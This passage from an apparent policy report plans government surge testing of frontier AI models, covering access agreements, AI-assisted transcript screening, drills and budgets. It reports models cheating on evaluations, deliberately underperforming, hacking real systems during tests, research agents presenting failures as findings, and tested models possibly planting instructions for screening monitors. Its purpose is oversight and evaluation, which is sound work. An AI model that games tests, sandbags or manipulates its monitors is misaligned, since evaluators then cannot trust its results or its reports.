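A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". It is reasonable for a government to repair its own networks first. But the official's claim that this has always been the policy seems hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in April, unless American testers had already finished with that model without announcing it.

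On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report from Reuters, which had received no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards are consistent with the reported reversal, but they concern only OpenAI, so they do not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

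Seventeen days passed between the two news reports. The prepared team in the worked example needs only 13 days for its whole evaluation, with two to get access and 11 from first login to report. UK AISI could presumably use the models released on 22 September as a customer, with their safeguards on, but it could not use Mythos 5.1 this way because Anthropic had restricted it to American organisations. UK AISI had its staff, tests and computers throughout, but they did not help with that model.

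### What a voluntary promise is worth

No British law obliged the companies to hand over their models, and the White House only made a request. Anthropic apparently complied with the request. It had good reason to, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company in that position will weigh a voluntary arrangement with a foreign institute against its relationship with the government that can block its exports.

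This makes a record of past cooperation a poor guide to the next emergency. Suppose developers keep 98% of their access promises for ordinary models but only 60% for models alarming enough to need a surge team, and that one model in 20 is alarming. They would keep about 96% of their promises overall (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%), but the government would still have a 40% chance of being refused access to an alarming model. If one model in 20 were alarming, only about two of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 would have involved such a model.

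The real figures could be better than this. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was fighting the US government in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A developer and a government can evidently maintain a testing agreement through a bitter dispute when both want to. The British case was different because the pressure came from a third party with power over the developer, and a contract between the developer and UK AISI could not have removed that power.

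A government in Britain's position therefore needs a promise from Washington as well as from the companies. It could ask that American evaluators test first and that its own team get the same version after a fixed delay, such as seven days, which is a guess at what both sides might accept. A fixed delay is easier to plan around than an open-ended one, because the British team could use the week to connect an older model and check its tests.

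### The clauses to settle

The table below lists suggested terms for a surge team's access agreement. The numbers come from the examples in earlier sections where possible, and a government should adjust them to its own tests.

| Clause | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A written request from a named official, a limited number of times a year |
| First login | Within 48 hours, including weekends |
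| Length of access | At least 14 days, with an option to extend |
| Versions | The near-final model with and without its safeguards, its full reasoning text, and notice of later changes |
| Rate limits | 14 million tokens per minute, at a price agreed beforehand |
| Internal models | Any model that the developer's staff use widely, even if it will never be released |
| Surge staff | A list of approved people, updated twice a year |
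| Confidentiality | No training on the test questions, and no disclosure of the developer's secrets |
| Publication | Five days for the developer to remove trade secrets, with no right to change the findings |
| Allies | Named institutes that may see the results or test the model themselves |
| Outside pressure | Notice within a day if another government asks the developer to delay or end access |

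The trigger for emergency access should not depend on the developer judging its own model dangerous, as that dependence weakens the American order. Developers will worry about constant requests, so the agreement should limit how many can be made. Three emergency requests a year would probably be enough, since ordinary testing would continue on its own schedule.

Testing an early version of the model gives the team more time to act on the results than testing a near-final one, but the results are less accurate and could be out of date by the launch, since the developer may go on training the model. The team can use an early version to check its connection and find out which tests are too easy, then repeat the important tests on the near-final version. It also needs to know whether the model it tested is the one the public receives. A version number is not enough to confirm this if the developer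 can change the filters or instructions around the model without changing the number.

The 30-day period in the executive order comes before a planned release, so it may never apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model. A government that waits for a launch date could miss the period when the country's most capable model is already in use.

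The list of surge staff may be the hardest clause to agree on. A reserve corps would probably include people who normally work for the developer's competitors. OpenAI is unlikely to want a Google researcher testing its unreleased model, even under a nondisclosure agreement. The government could keep such people away from the model and have them write tests, or judge transcripts after colleagues have removed signs of how the model works. University biologists and security specialists without shares in AI companies should be much easier to approve. The developer should still check every name beforehand, because an argument over one person could use up the 48 hours.

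The developer's automatic monitoring may treat a biologist's test questions as an attack and block the account, as at least one company did to GAO. The agreement should name a contact who can restore access within an hour at any time of day. The executive order mentions confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so developers will want these protections in a separate contract.

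### Developers' objections

Besides the risk of leaks, developers have reason to hesitate because testing can delay a launch. Nolan cites a report that, during the American review, models would be kept in high-security environments where the company's own employees had limited access. Losing its best model for up to 30 days would seriously hurt a company that uses the model to write its software. A surge agreement needn't impose this, because testers can use a model on the developer's servers while everyone else keeps working with it. The team should ask for limits on internal use only if it finds evidence that such use is dangerous.

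A reduced-safeguard version is also risky in the testers' hands. UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during a test with the safeguards off, so developers can fairly ask to see a team's network controls before granting access. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they hold sensitive details about models. Both concerns are stronger reasons for the preparations described earlier than for refusing access. A team with approved sandbox settings and a rehearsed procedure can address them better than one that is still setting up its computers.

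If ten countries each asked for two weeks with every important model, a developer would have testers on its systems almost constantly. Governments could reduce the burden by letting one institute test a model first and share its methods and results with the others. That saves effort only if the other governments trust the first tester and the first tester is free to share. The events of September 2026 make both conditions harder to assume, so a second country may reasonably insist on running a few of its most important tests itself.

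### Voluntary or binding access?

Voluntary access has produced most of the evidence that governments have about frontier models. Developers gave CAISI and UK AISI model versions with reduced safeguards, though no law required it. A company that wants the test to succeed can also help with the harness and explain strange results, whereas a reluctant one could comply with a legal order and still supply a slow connection and no help. Voluntary agreements are also quick to revise, which helps when the tests change every few months.

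The most worrying developer may not sign a voluntary agreement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Competition makes refusal more likely, because a company that accepts two weeks of testing may lose ground to one that refuses. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by applying to both.

Critics of compulsory testing fear that developers would end up needing a licence to release software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already describes the secret American framework as "de facto" licensing. But a law could require developers to give testers access within 48 hours and still let them choose the launch date. An alarming result would still create strong pressure to delay, but ministers would have to argue for a delay openly or use some other legal power.

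A law along these lines would be most effective in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency rather than the national security agencies to oversee frontier models. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the GAO tests and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in 2027. She plans to look into requiring more rigorous safety testing, but neither effort has produced a law.

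Other countries can pass their own laws but may find them hard to enforce against an American developer. If the US government forbids an export, a British fine will not make the model available. The developer might also delay its launch in the country that passed the law, which would protect the public there from some misuse but leave the government knowing less about a model that foreign attackers could still use. These countries should sign agreements with developers, ask the US government for a fixed order of testing, and arrange to receive an ally's results if their own access fails. They should also keep their ordinary customer accounts open, because their surge teams may have no other access in an emergency.

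## Using AI assistance to stretch a small team

A small team can run out of working hours before its access to the model ends. In METR's experience, repairing tasks, restarting runs and examining transcripts can take far longer than the runs themselves. Testers can hand part of this work to an AI assistant, meaning a model separate from the one they are testing.

### Writing and repairing tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how much agents can do alone. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and access to the open web. Researchers who wrote the original papers, including some at UK AISI, then graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

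The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents made mistakes that would be dangerous in an evaluation. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tried their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ideas when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. One grader called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. An agent that designed a hacking test this way might try three kinds of attack, see them fail, and report that the model lacked the ability.

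Other AI models also reviewed the agents' work and found many of the faults that the human graders found. But their reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, though METR's staff also found none of the evaluations useful that models designed for them.

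A specialist should therefore decide which ability to test and what counts as success, and let the assistant build the task. A biologist could describe one failed experiment and its hidden error, and the assistant could write 30 variations with grading guidance and the code for Inspect. For a hacking task, the assistant could set up the machines, write sample answers to test the scorer, and fix the task until the scorer grades them correctly. A person still has to try the task from its instructions, because an assistant that misunderstood the assignment may have built the same mistake into the task, the solution and the scorer.

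This checking can quickly become the new bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

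The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. That is less reassuring for an evaluation team, because a faulty test can produce a wrong score without the visible failure that faulty product code often causes, and nobody then has a reason to undo the change.

The team should limit an AI assistant's output to what its specialists have time to check. Suppose an assistant drafts 200 tasks overnight and each takes a specialist two hours to check. Four specialists working eight hours a day would need 12.5 days, almost all of a 14-day access period. They could check 20 tasks in a little over a day.

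Newcomers should also practise with the assistant before an emergency. A study by He et al. at one company found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. The company was unusually favourable to AI and its developers chose when to adopt it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A two-week surge would probably end before an inexperienced user saw much of the benefit.

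### Improving prompts and operating runs

Before a team changes a prompt, it has to know why the model failed, and a pass rate counts every failure the same way, whatever the cause. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said the task couldn't be solved with the information provided.

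An assistant can sort the failures with Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs. *Inspect Scout* lists refusals, badly configured environments and evaluation awareness among the problems it can detect. The tool reads Inspect's logs directly, so a team that already uses Inspect does not have to convert them.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, used Scout to build a detector for refusals. Their first version searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and it missed refusals that were phrased differently. In the second version, a language model read each transcript and chose among four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. The second version reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled examples, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real refusals that the detector finds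 with the share of its alarms that are correct.

That result is probably near the best a team can expect, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a researcher on the project labelled the examples. The guide also names two different models as the one that achieved the score, so a team should test its own detector before relying on it.

With the failures sorted, the assistant can improve the prompts in a loop:

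1. It runs the model on practice tasks and groups the failures by cause.
2. It proposes a change for each cause, such as a clearer statement of the goal for a model that gives up early.
3. It reruns the tasks and keeps the changes that help.
4. A person approves the best version, and the team runs it on fresh tasks.

Software can automate the second and third steps. GEPA, for example, keeps rewriting a prompt until it performs well enough on a set of examples. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for detector prompts, but a team could also use it on prompts for the model under test. In July 2025, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, which the team could adapt into instructions for the assistant.

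The main cost is model use. Trying 20 prompts on 10 tasks, three times each, takes 600 runs. At 5 million tokens per run and the earlier illustrative price of $5.60 per million, that comes to $16,800. At 100 million tokens per run, it would cost $336,000, so the team should do most of this search on short tasks.

In automated auditing, one model holds entire conversations with the model under test, playing its users and simulating its tools, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that does this, in October 2025. A team could use it to look for deception or manipulation before writing a proper test. Its findings would be leads for people to investigate, because models both provoke the behavior and score it.

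During the runs, an assistant can restart crashed machines and tell the team when a tool stops working. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug, but they managed resources poorly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. The team should therefore set the number of attempts, budgets and time limits in software, rather than let the assistant decide when a model has had enough chances.

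An assistant can also look for weaknesses in the testing system itself. Engineers at AISI gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access to a trial copy of their platform and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In a second exercise, a security specialist directed the model and approved each action before it ran. A surge team could search its sandboxes for weaknesses in the same way, well before an emergency.

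### Screening 4,000 transcripts

Reading transcripts takes more time than any of these jobs. If an evaluation produces 4,000 of them and each takes 20 minutes, reading them all takes 1,333 hours. Four people working eight hours a day would need about 42 days.

CAISI built a screening tool to avoid this. According to NIST, three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. Each model outputs its findings, the relevant message numbers and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence was at least 5.

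CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too many cases as possible cheating, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the tool misses. According to NIST, the tool became much more reliable once the reviewers had the intended solutions. Without them, the reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions as cheating.

METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to measure how well such tools work. People checked 2,690 of them for cheating, deliberate underperformance and similar behaviour. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best screening models caught 80% to 90% of the real cases. The table uses the upper end of that range and assumes that 2% of the 4,000 transcripts contain a problem.

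| | Transcripts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| All, without screening | 4,000 | 1,333 hours |
| Problems that the screen flags | 72 | 24 hours |
| False alarms | 196 | 65 hours |
| **Total flagged** | **268** | **89 hours** |
| Problems that the screen misses | 8 | – |

Screening cuts the reading by 93% but misses eight problems, and nearly three in four flagged transcripts are false alarms. Reading so many false alarms is dull, and readers may start to approve transcripts without thinking, much as the overloaded reviewers at the software company approved more changes without comment.

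The team will not know that the number missed is eight. It can read a random sample of the 3,732 unflagged transcripts, but a sample of 200 takes another 67 hours and gives little reassurance. If a share *m* of the unflagged transcripts contains a problem, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − *m*)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 1.5%, so a clean sample is compatible with about 56 missed problems. To lower that limit to eight, people would have to read about 1,060 unflagged transcripts without finding a problem, which takes more than 350 hours.

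Planting transcripts with known problems among the others gives a better estimate of how many problems the screen misses, for less work. Suppose the team adds 50 transcripts in which people have already confirmed a problem, and the screen flags 45 of them. Its true detection rate is then probably between 79% and 96% (the 95% Wilson interval). If readers also confirm 72 problems among the other flagged transcripts, the screen has probably missed between 3 and 20. Reading the 45 planted transcripts adds 15 hours. If readers don't know which transcripts were planted, the team can also measure how often they overlook a problem.

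This works only if the planted cases resemble what the new model does. METR has released 7,179 of the labelled runs in its MALT dataset, which a team could use to start with. But METR warns that MALT has few natural examples of bad behaviour and that many of the prompted ones are obvious. Screening models may also have been trained on the public runs. A permanent institute should therefore save every case its staff confirm and keep some secret for planting in later evaluations.

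The example's results are sensitive to two of its assumptions. One is the 2% problem rate, which is low compared with UK AISI's tests, where The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. At 14.1%, the same screen would flag about 680 transcripts, which would take 227 hours to read, and would miss 56 problems.

Twenty minutes per transcript may also be far too short. AISI found that many of its transcripts were as long as a novel. At 250 words a minute, a person needs six hours to read 90,000 words, so reading 268 such transcripts in full would take about 1,600 hours. Readers therefore have to start from the message numbers the screening models supply and read only the surrounding passages, plus a few complete transcripts as a check. Screening is much cheaper than human reading. At 120,000 tokens per transcript and $4 per million tokens, three models could read all 4,000 transcripts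 for less than $6,000.

Screening models need access to the commands and their results as well as the reasoning text. CyberScoop quotes UK AISI's finding that models often did not reason about their cheating in the text they wrote before acting. METR found that reasoning text made little difference in detecting cheating, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. But it was essential for detecting deliberate underperformance, which may leave no other trace.

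People should read the most important transcripts whatever the screen's results. In the earlier testing plan, five important tasks received 33 attempts each. Reading all 165 transcripts would take 55 hours at 20 minutes each, which is worth doing because ministers would act on these results. AISI still has people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

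### Drafting the report

The largest recorded time saving is in writing first drafts. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a program called AutoIND cut the time needed to draft applications to test new drugs by about 97%. Like evaluation reports, these applications require writers to put large amounts of technical data into a standard format.

The figure covers only the first draft, and people still had to complete and correct the text. In the worked example, the prepared team had two days for its report. If writing took one day and checking took the other, AutoIND's rate would save almost all of the writing time but no checking time.

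The assistant should work from a template the team has agreed in advance. It can fill in the tables, describe the test conditions, and link every number to its source log so that a person can check it in seconds. It should not write the conclusions, which need to be short and clear enough for a minister with ten minutes to read the report. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the page limit despite clear instructions, and they wrote so densely that one grader could not tell what mattered.

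An assistant can also criticise a draft that people have written. In a survey at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, 53.9% of the authors and reviewers who responded found AI reviews of the papers useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). An AI review takes only a few minutes, so it is worth getting as long as a specialist outside the team also reads the draft.

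### When the assistant is not independent

The best assistant may come from the company whose model the team is testing. If the team uses it, the company could see the secret tests and learn which results worry the testers. The company could also change the assistant during the evaluation without intending harm, for example by updating its filters.

A second supplier solves this problem, but it is likely to be a direct competitor of the developer, and the transcripts of an unreleased model contain the developer's secrets. The access agreement should name the assistants that may process transcripts. If the developer objects to every rival's assistant, the government can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

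The assistant may also share the tested model's weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. If the tested model treats a forbidden shortcut as a clever solution, an assistant based on a similar model may do the same.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Still, 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

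Adding more screening models helps less if they share blind spots. If three models each miss 10% of problems independently, and people read everything that any of them flags, only 0.1% of problems escape, but the false alarm rate rises to about 14%, which means 213 hours of reading in the example. Models that share blind spots would require the same extra reading and miss far more than 0.1%. The team should use the hidden known cases to measure the true miss rate and decide whether a second or third model is worth the extra reading.

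Transcripts can also interfere with the assistant. Dubois and colleagues saw screening models continue the hacking task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript. Other models may refuse to analyse dangerous material. A team that tests hacking or biology might therefore need a version of its assistant with reduced safeguards, and should ask for one before the emergency. A tested model could also write instructions to the screening model into its output, so the team should give screening models no tools and clearly mark where each transcript begins and ends.

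A secure enclave without an outside connection may have no commercial assistant available, so an open-weight model is the natural replacement. The UK AI Security Institute designed Inspect to also work with models on local machines. The security official has to approve the model beforehand, and some officials may object to a model from a rival country.

Open-weight models tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, as CAISI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a team that developed its screening with a commercial model cannot assume that an open-weight replacement will catch 90% of problems. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole detector after any change of model. The team should do this with its known cases before the emergency, and plan for more human reading if the replacement performs worse.

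### Which decisions people should keep

People should decide what question a test answers and when a failure is convincing. No software can check these decisions, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made this kind of judgement badly. If an assistant reports that a model cannot do something, a specialist should ask what else the assistant tried and name at least one further attempt before accepting the result.

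People, rather than the AI assistant, should also decide how to score suspected cheating. An assistant can find the suspect runs and quote the evidence, but the scoring rule can affect the results more than anything the assistant finds, as it did for METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone has to be able to defend the rule to the developer and to ministers.

A monitoring model should be able to stop a run immediately, as the person on duty can, because speed matters and a mistaken stop does little harm. Restarting a run, opening a network connection or raising a budget can wait a few minutes for a person to approve it, and a mistake could harm someone outside the test.

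The final judgement for ministers should include the names of the people who made it. Those people should have read the decisive transcripts themselves, because officials will ask how sure they are, and an AI assistant's confidence score is a poor answer when a government is considering whether to ask a company to delay a launch.

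## Rehearsing, maintaining and checking readiness

A surge team should not have to make these decisions for the first time in an emergency, and the institute that equips it needs to know whether people new to the equipment can use it. The institute can find out by running a timed drill in which it brings in, at a day's notice, a few experts who have never seen its systems and asks them to evaluate a newly released open-weight model. Anyone may download such a model, so the institute does not need the developer's permission.

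### Pass marks for a drill

The marks below are proposals for a three-day drill, which is much shorter than the prepared team's 13-day evaluation. An institute should adjust them after its first drill.

| Measurement | Pass mark | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| First login | Everyone working within 4 hours | Expired accounts, missing laptops |
| First valid score | Within 24 hours | Trouble hosting or connecting the model |
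| Agreement with a stored result | Within 36 hours, and within the range that chance allows | Changed software, or a badly configured model |
| Stopped run | Within 10 minutes of a planted alarm | Nobody watching, or unclear authority |
| First written finding | Within 72 hours | Slow reading of transcripts, or no template |

A score counts as valid only if someone has read some of the transcripts behind it and the log records the model, the software versions and the settings. Otherwise a team could meet the 24-hour target with a score from a broken tool.

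A model released this week has no stored result, so the permanent staff can create one by running the same tests first and withholding the scores until the newcomers have theirs. The newcomers should also compare their scores with the developer's published ones. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that compressed weights, bugs in the software that runs the model or a wrong conversation template can make a model perform worse without any visible error. The risk is greatest when evaluators host the model themselves, as they would in this drill.

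To rehearse a stopped run, the organiser plants a command that tries to reach an outside address. The person on duty has to stop the run and refuse to restart it until the named official approves.

The written finding can be one page. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. The newcomers should therefore start from a draft that already names the decision and fill in the evidence.

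Passing one or two drills is weak evidence that the equipment is ready. Equipment with a fault that would make it fail in one emergency in five would still pass two independent drills in a row 64% of the time (0.8²). A failed drill is more informative because it usually points to something the staff can repair. With a reserve corps of 30 and six new people per drill, two drills a year would leave the institute with no newcomers after two and a half years. Later drills would show how fast a practised team can work, which is closer to what ministers would get in a real emergency.

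A drill with an open-weight model does not test the access agreements, so once a year the institute should invoke the emergency clause with each developer for a model already on sale and time how long the reduced-safeguard version takes to arrive. It should also run part of one drill inside the secure facility.

### The joint testing exercises

The closest public examples of such rehearsals are three exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's new role as its coordinator.

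In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. They used two frameworks between them, Inspect and Moonshot. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
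|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. If the published error margins are standard errors, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points between two institutes. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points once the teams aligned these settings.

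The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, not because anyone had made an error. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. A minister who saw only the British score would have rated the model lower than one who saw only the American score. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across prompts and agreeing on methods before testing.

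The second exercise covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). As a result of this exercise, the organisers of the third used two AI judges instead of one, asked human graders to record more about the quality of each answer, and kept the AI judges' verdicts off the graders' main sheets to avoid influencing the graders.

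*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that third exercise, which tested agents. In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. They made ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference to the scores. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no additional successes, but both models were much weaker than today's best, and a stronger one might have used the extra tokens well. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly hurt the performance of one of the two models, though the report's analysis and its list of key findings differ on which one.

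Removing a tool affected token use far more than the score. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, both models found ways around the loss, but on one benchmark token use rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A drill should therefore compare both the score and the tokens per run with the stored figures, since a broken tool may affect token use before it noticeably affects the score.

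Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search of the transcripts from one benchmark found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The search was crude, and the models could often have solved the tasks another way, so these figures overstate the number of successes lost. In one clear case, the instructions for a decryption task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Those failures lowered the score on the whole benchmark by only half a percentage point, but the score on that task by 40 points. A surge team could easily overlook such an error in its overall score and then mislead ministers who cared mainly about that task.

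In the exercise's other part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the AI judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges' instructions at first defined only failures, so the organisers had to rewrite them to define success as well. They also repaired some of the simulated tools after the test runs, but could not fix them all.

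All three exercises were planned research projects rather than emergency drills. Participants chose the models and tests beforehand, the first group met weekly, and nobody had to deliver a finding to a minister by a deadline. Even so, the hacking teams had time for only two alternative prompts because the models took so long on the tasks. The United States is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise, although the third used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

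The exercises provide a realistic list of faults to plant in a drill: a scorer that misreads correct answers, a token limit that cuts off the model's reasoning, a missing tool and a wrong file name. An organiser can plant two of them and count how many the newcomers find before they write their report. The network plans further work on best practice for agents, and Britain, as coordinator, could propose that the next joint exercise start without warning and have a time limit.

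### A calendar for upkeep

Equipment that passed a drill in January may fail in June because an account has expired or a contract has ended. Surge accounts are especially likely to fail because many government systems disable accounts left unused for a few months. The calendar below covers the parts most likely to lapse.

| When | Job |
|---|---|
| Every week | Run a short test on a stored model, and log in with a surge account chosen at random |
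| Every month | Try the newest software on a separate copy, and adopt it only if the old scores still hold |
| Every three months | Claim the reserved processors for an evening, replace expiring keys, and ring each developer's emergency contact |
| Every six months | Add harder tasks, update the list of approved experts, and hold a drill |
| Every year | Renew access agreements, spending approval and the secure room's accreditation |
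| After any reorganisation | Confirm in writing that every agreement still applies |

The surge team should test its reserved computing by claiming it, because other users may have come to depend on it. If an official has promised the team 16 processors within four hours, for example, the staff who run the machines may not know about the promise. Agreements with different developers should end in different months, so that one delay in the legal department does not leave the team without access to any models.

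Work on new tasks needs to start earliest. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The data company Scale AI and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first test about 20 months later, in October 2026. Writing the questions may have taken only part of that time. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, so the test can still measure improvement.

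Scale says it has kept the questions out of general circulation. But it has tested about 30 frontier models, and if it did so over ordinary connections, several developers' servers have received the questions.

### A yearly budget

The estimate below covers equipment for one surge team, which is an additional cost beyond the salaries of a permanent institute. Several figures come from earlier examples. The processor and secure-room prices are rough guesses, and the quantities are assumptions that a government should replace with its own.

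| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Four technical staff at IFP's $350,000 each | $1.40 million |
| Simulated networks | Two new ones, each taking five people five months | $1.46 million |
| Human baselines | Ten long tasks, with three attempts at each | $0.75 million |
| Processors | Sixteen H200s, rented all year at $4 an hour each | $0.56 million |
| Secure room | Guards, repairs and accreditation | $1.00 million |
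| Reserve experts | Thirty people for ten days each | $0.40 million |
| Routine checks | Model use for weekly tests | $0.10 million |
| Emergency fund | Model use for one full evaluation | $0.90 million |
| **Total** | | **$6.57 million** |

About 60% of the money pays for people's time, and most of that goes into keeping the tests hard enough. The total excludes the cost of building a secure room and assumes one emergency a year. A second emergency would add only $0.9 million in model use, plus the experts' pay, because everything else would already be in place.

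### Does unused equipment go to waste?

Equipment kept only for emergencies would quickly become outdated. After a year in storage, its copy of the Inspect framework would be about 90 releases behind if the recent pace of releases continued. By then, the newest models might also score near the maximum on even the hardest tests. A finance ministry could reasonably refuse to fund equipment that becomes outdated before anyone needs it.

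Supporters of preparation can reply that permanent staff should use the same equipment every day, as they do at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI describes Inspect as the basis of many of its frontier evaluations and its Engineering Playbook as a snapshot that it will keep updating. Outside organisations such as METR also contribute improvements to Inspect because their own work depends on it. Daily use would also prevent much of the waste that critics object to. In the budget above, only the processors, the secure room and the emergency fund could sit idle, and together they make up 37% of the total. Permanent staff can use the processors and the room between emergencies, and the fund stays unspent unless it is needed.

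Daily use doesn't reveal every problem, though, because experienced staff work around faults without noticing them. They know which error message to ignore and whom to ask for a password, but newcomers don't. Ordinary work also doesn't test the surge accounts, the emergency clauses or the right to displace other users. An institute that uses its equipment constantly may also have no spare processors on the day a surge team arrives. It still needs drills, but they can concentrate on the problems that daily use misses or creates.

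The reply also presupposes a permanent staff large enough to keep the equipment in use, which is doubtful in the United States.

### Capacity in late 2026

In November 2026 the Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. CAISSI's figure is uncertain, since Mahmood counted $30 million in total since 2024 with no regular annual funding, and IFP estimated an operating budget of $15 million. The surge equipment budgeted above would cost between 44% and 66% of CAISSI's annual budget, depending on which annual figure is right, and about 8% of UK AISI's. Mahmood counted 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISSI in March 2026, compared with UK AISI's 100 or more technical staff.

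CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that one director was dismissed after four days, the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Raman then became acting director. Raman also runs NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In an emergency, someone has to approve spending and call a developer's chief executive within hours, which is harder for an acting director with another full-time job.

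The centre's independence is in doubt as well. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a 12 October report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three make up at least a tenth of the staff Mahmood counted in March. The request for informal reports to a White House office, described earlier, became public in November.

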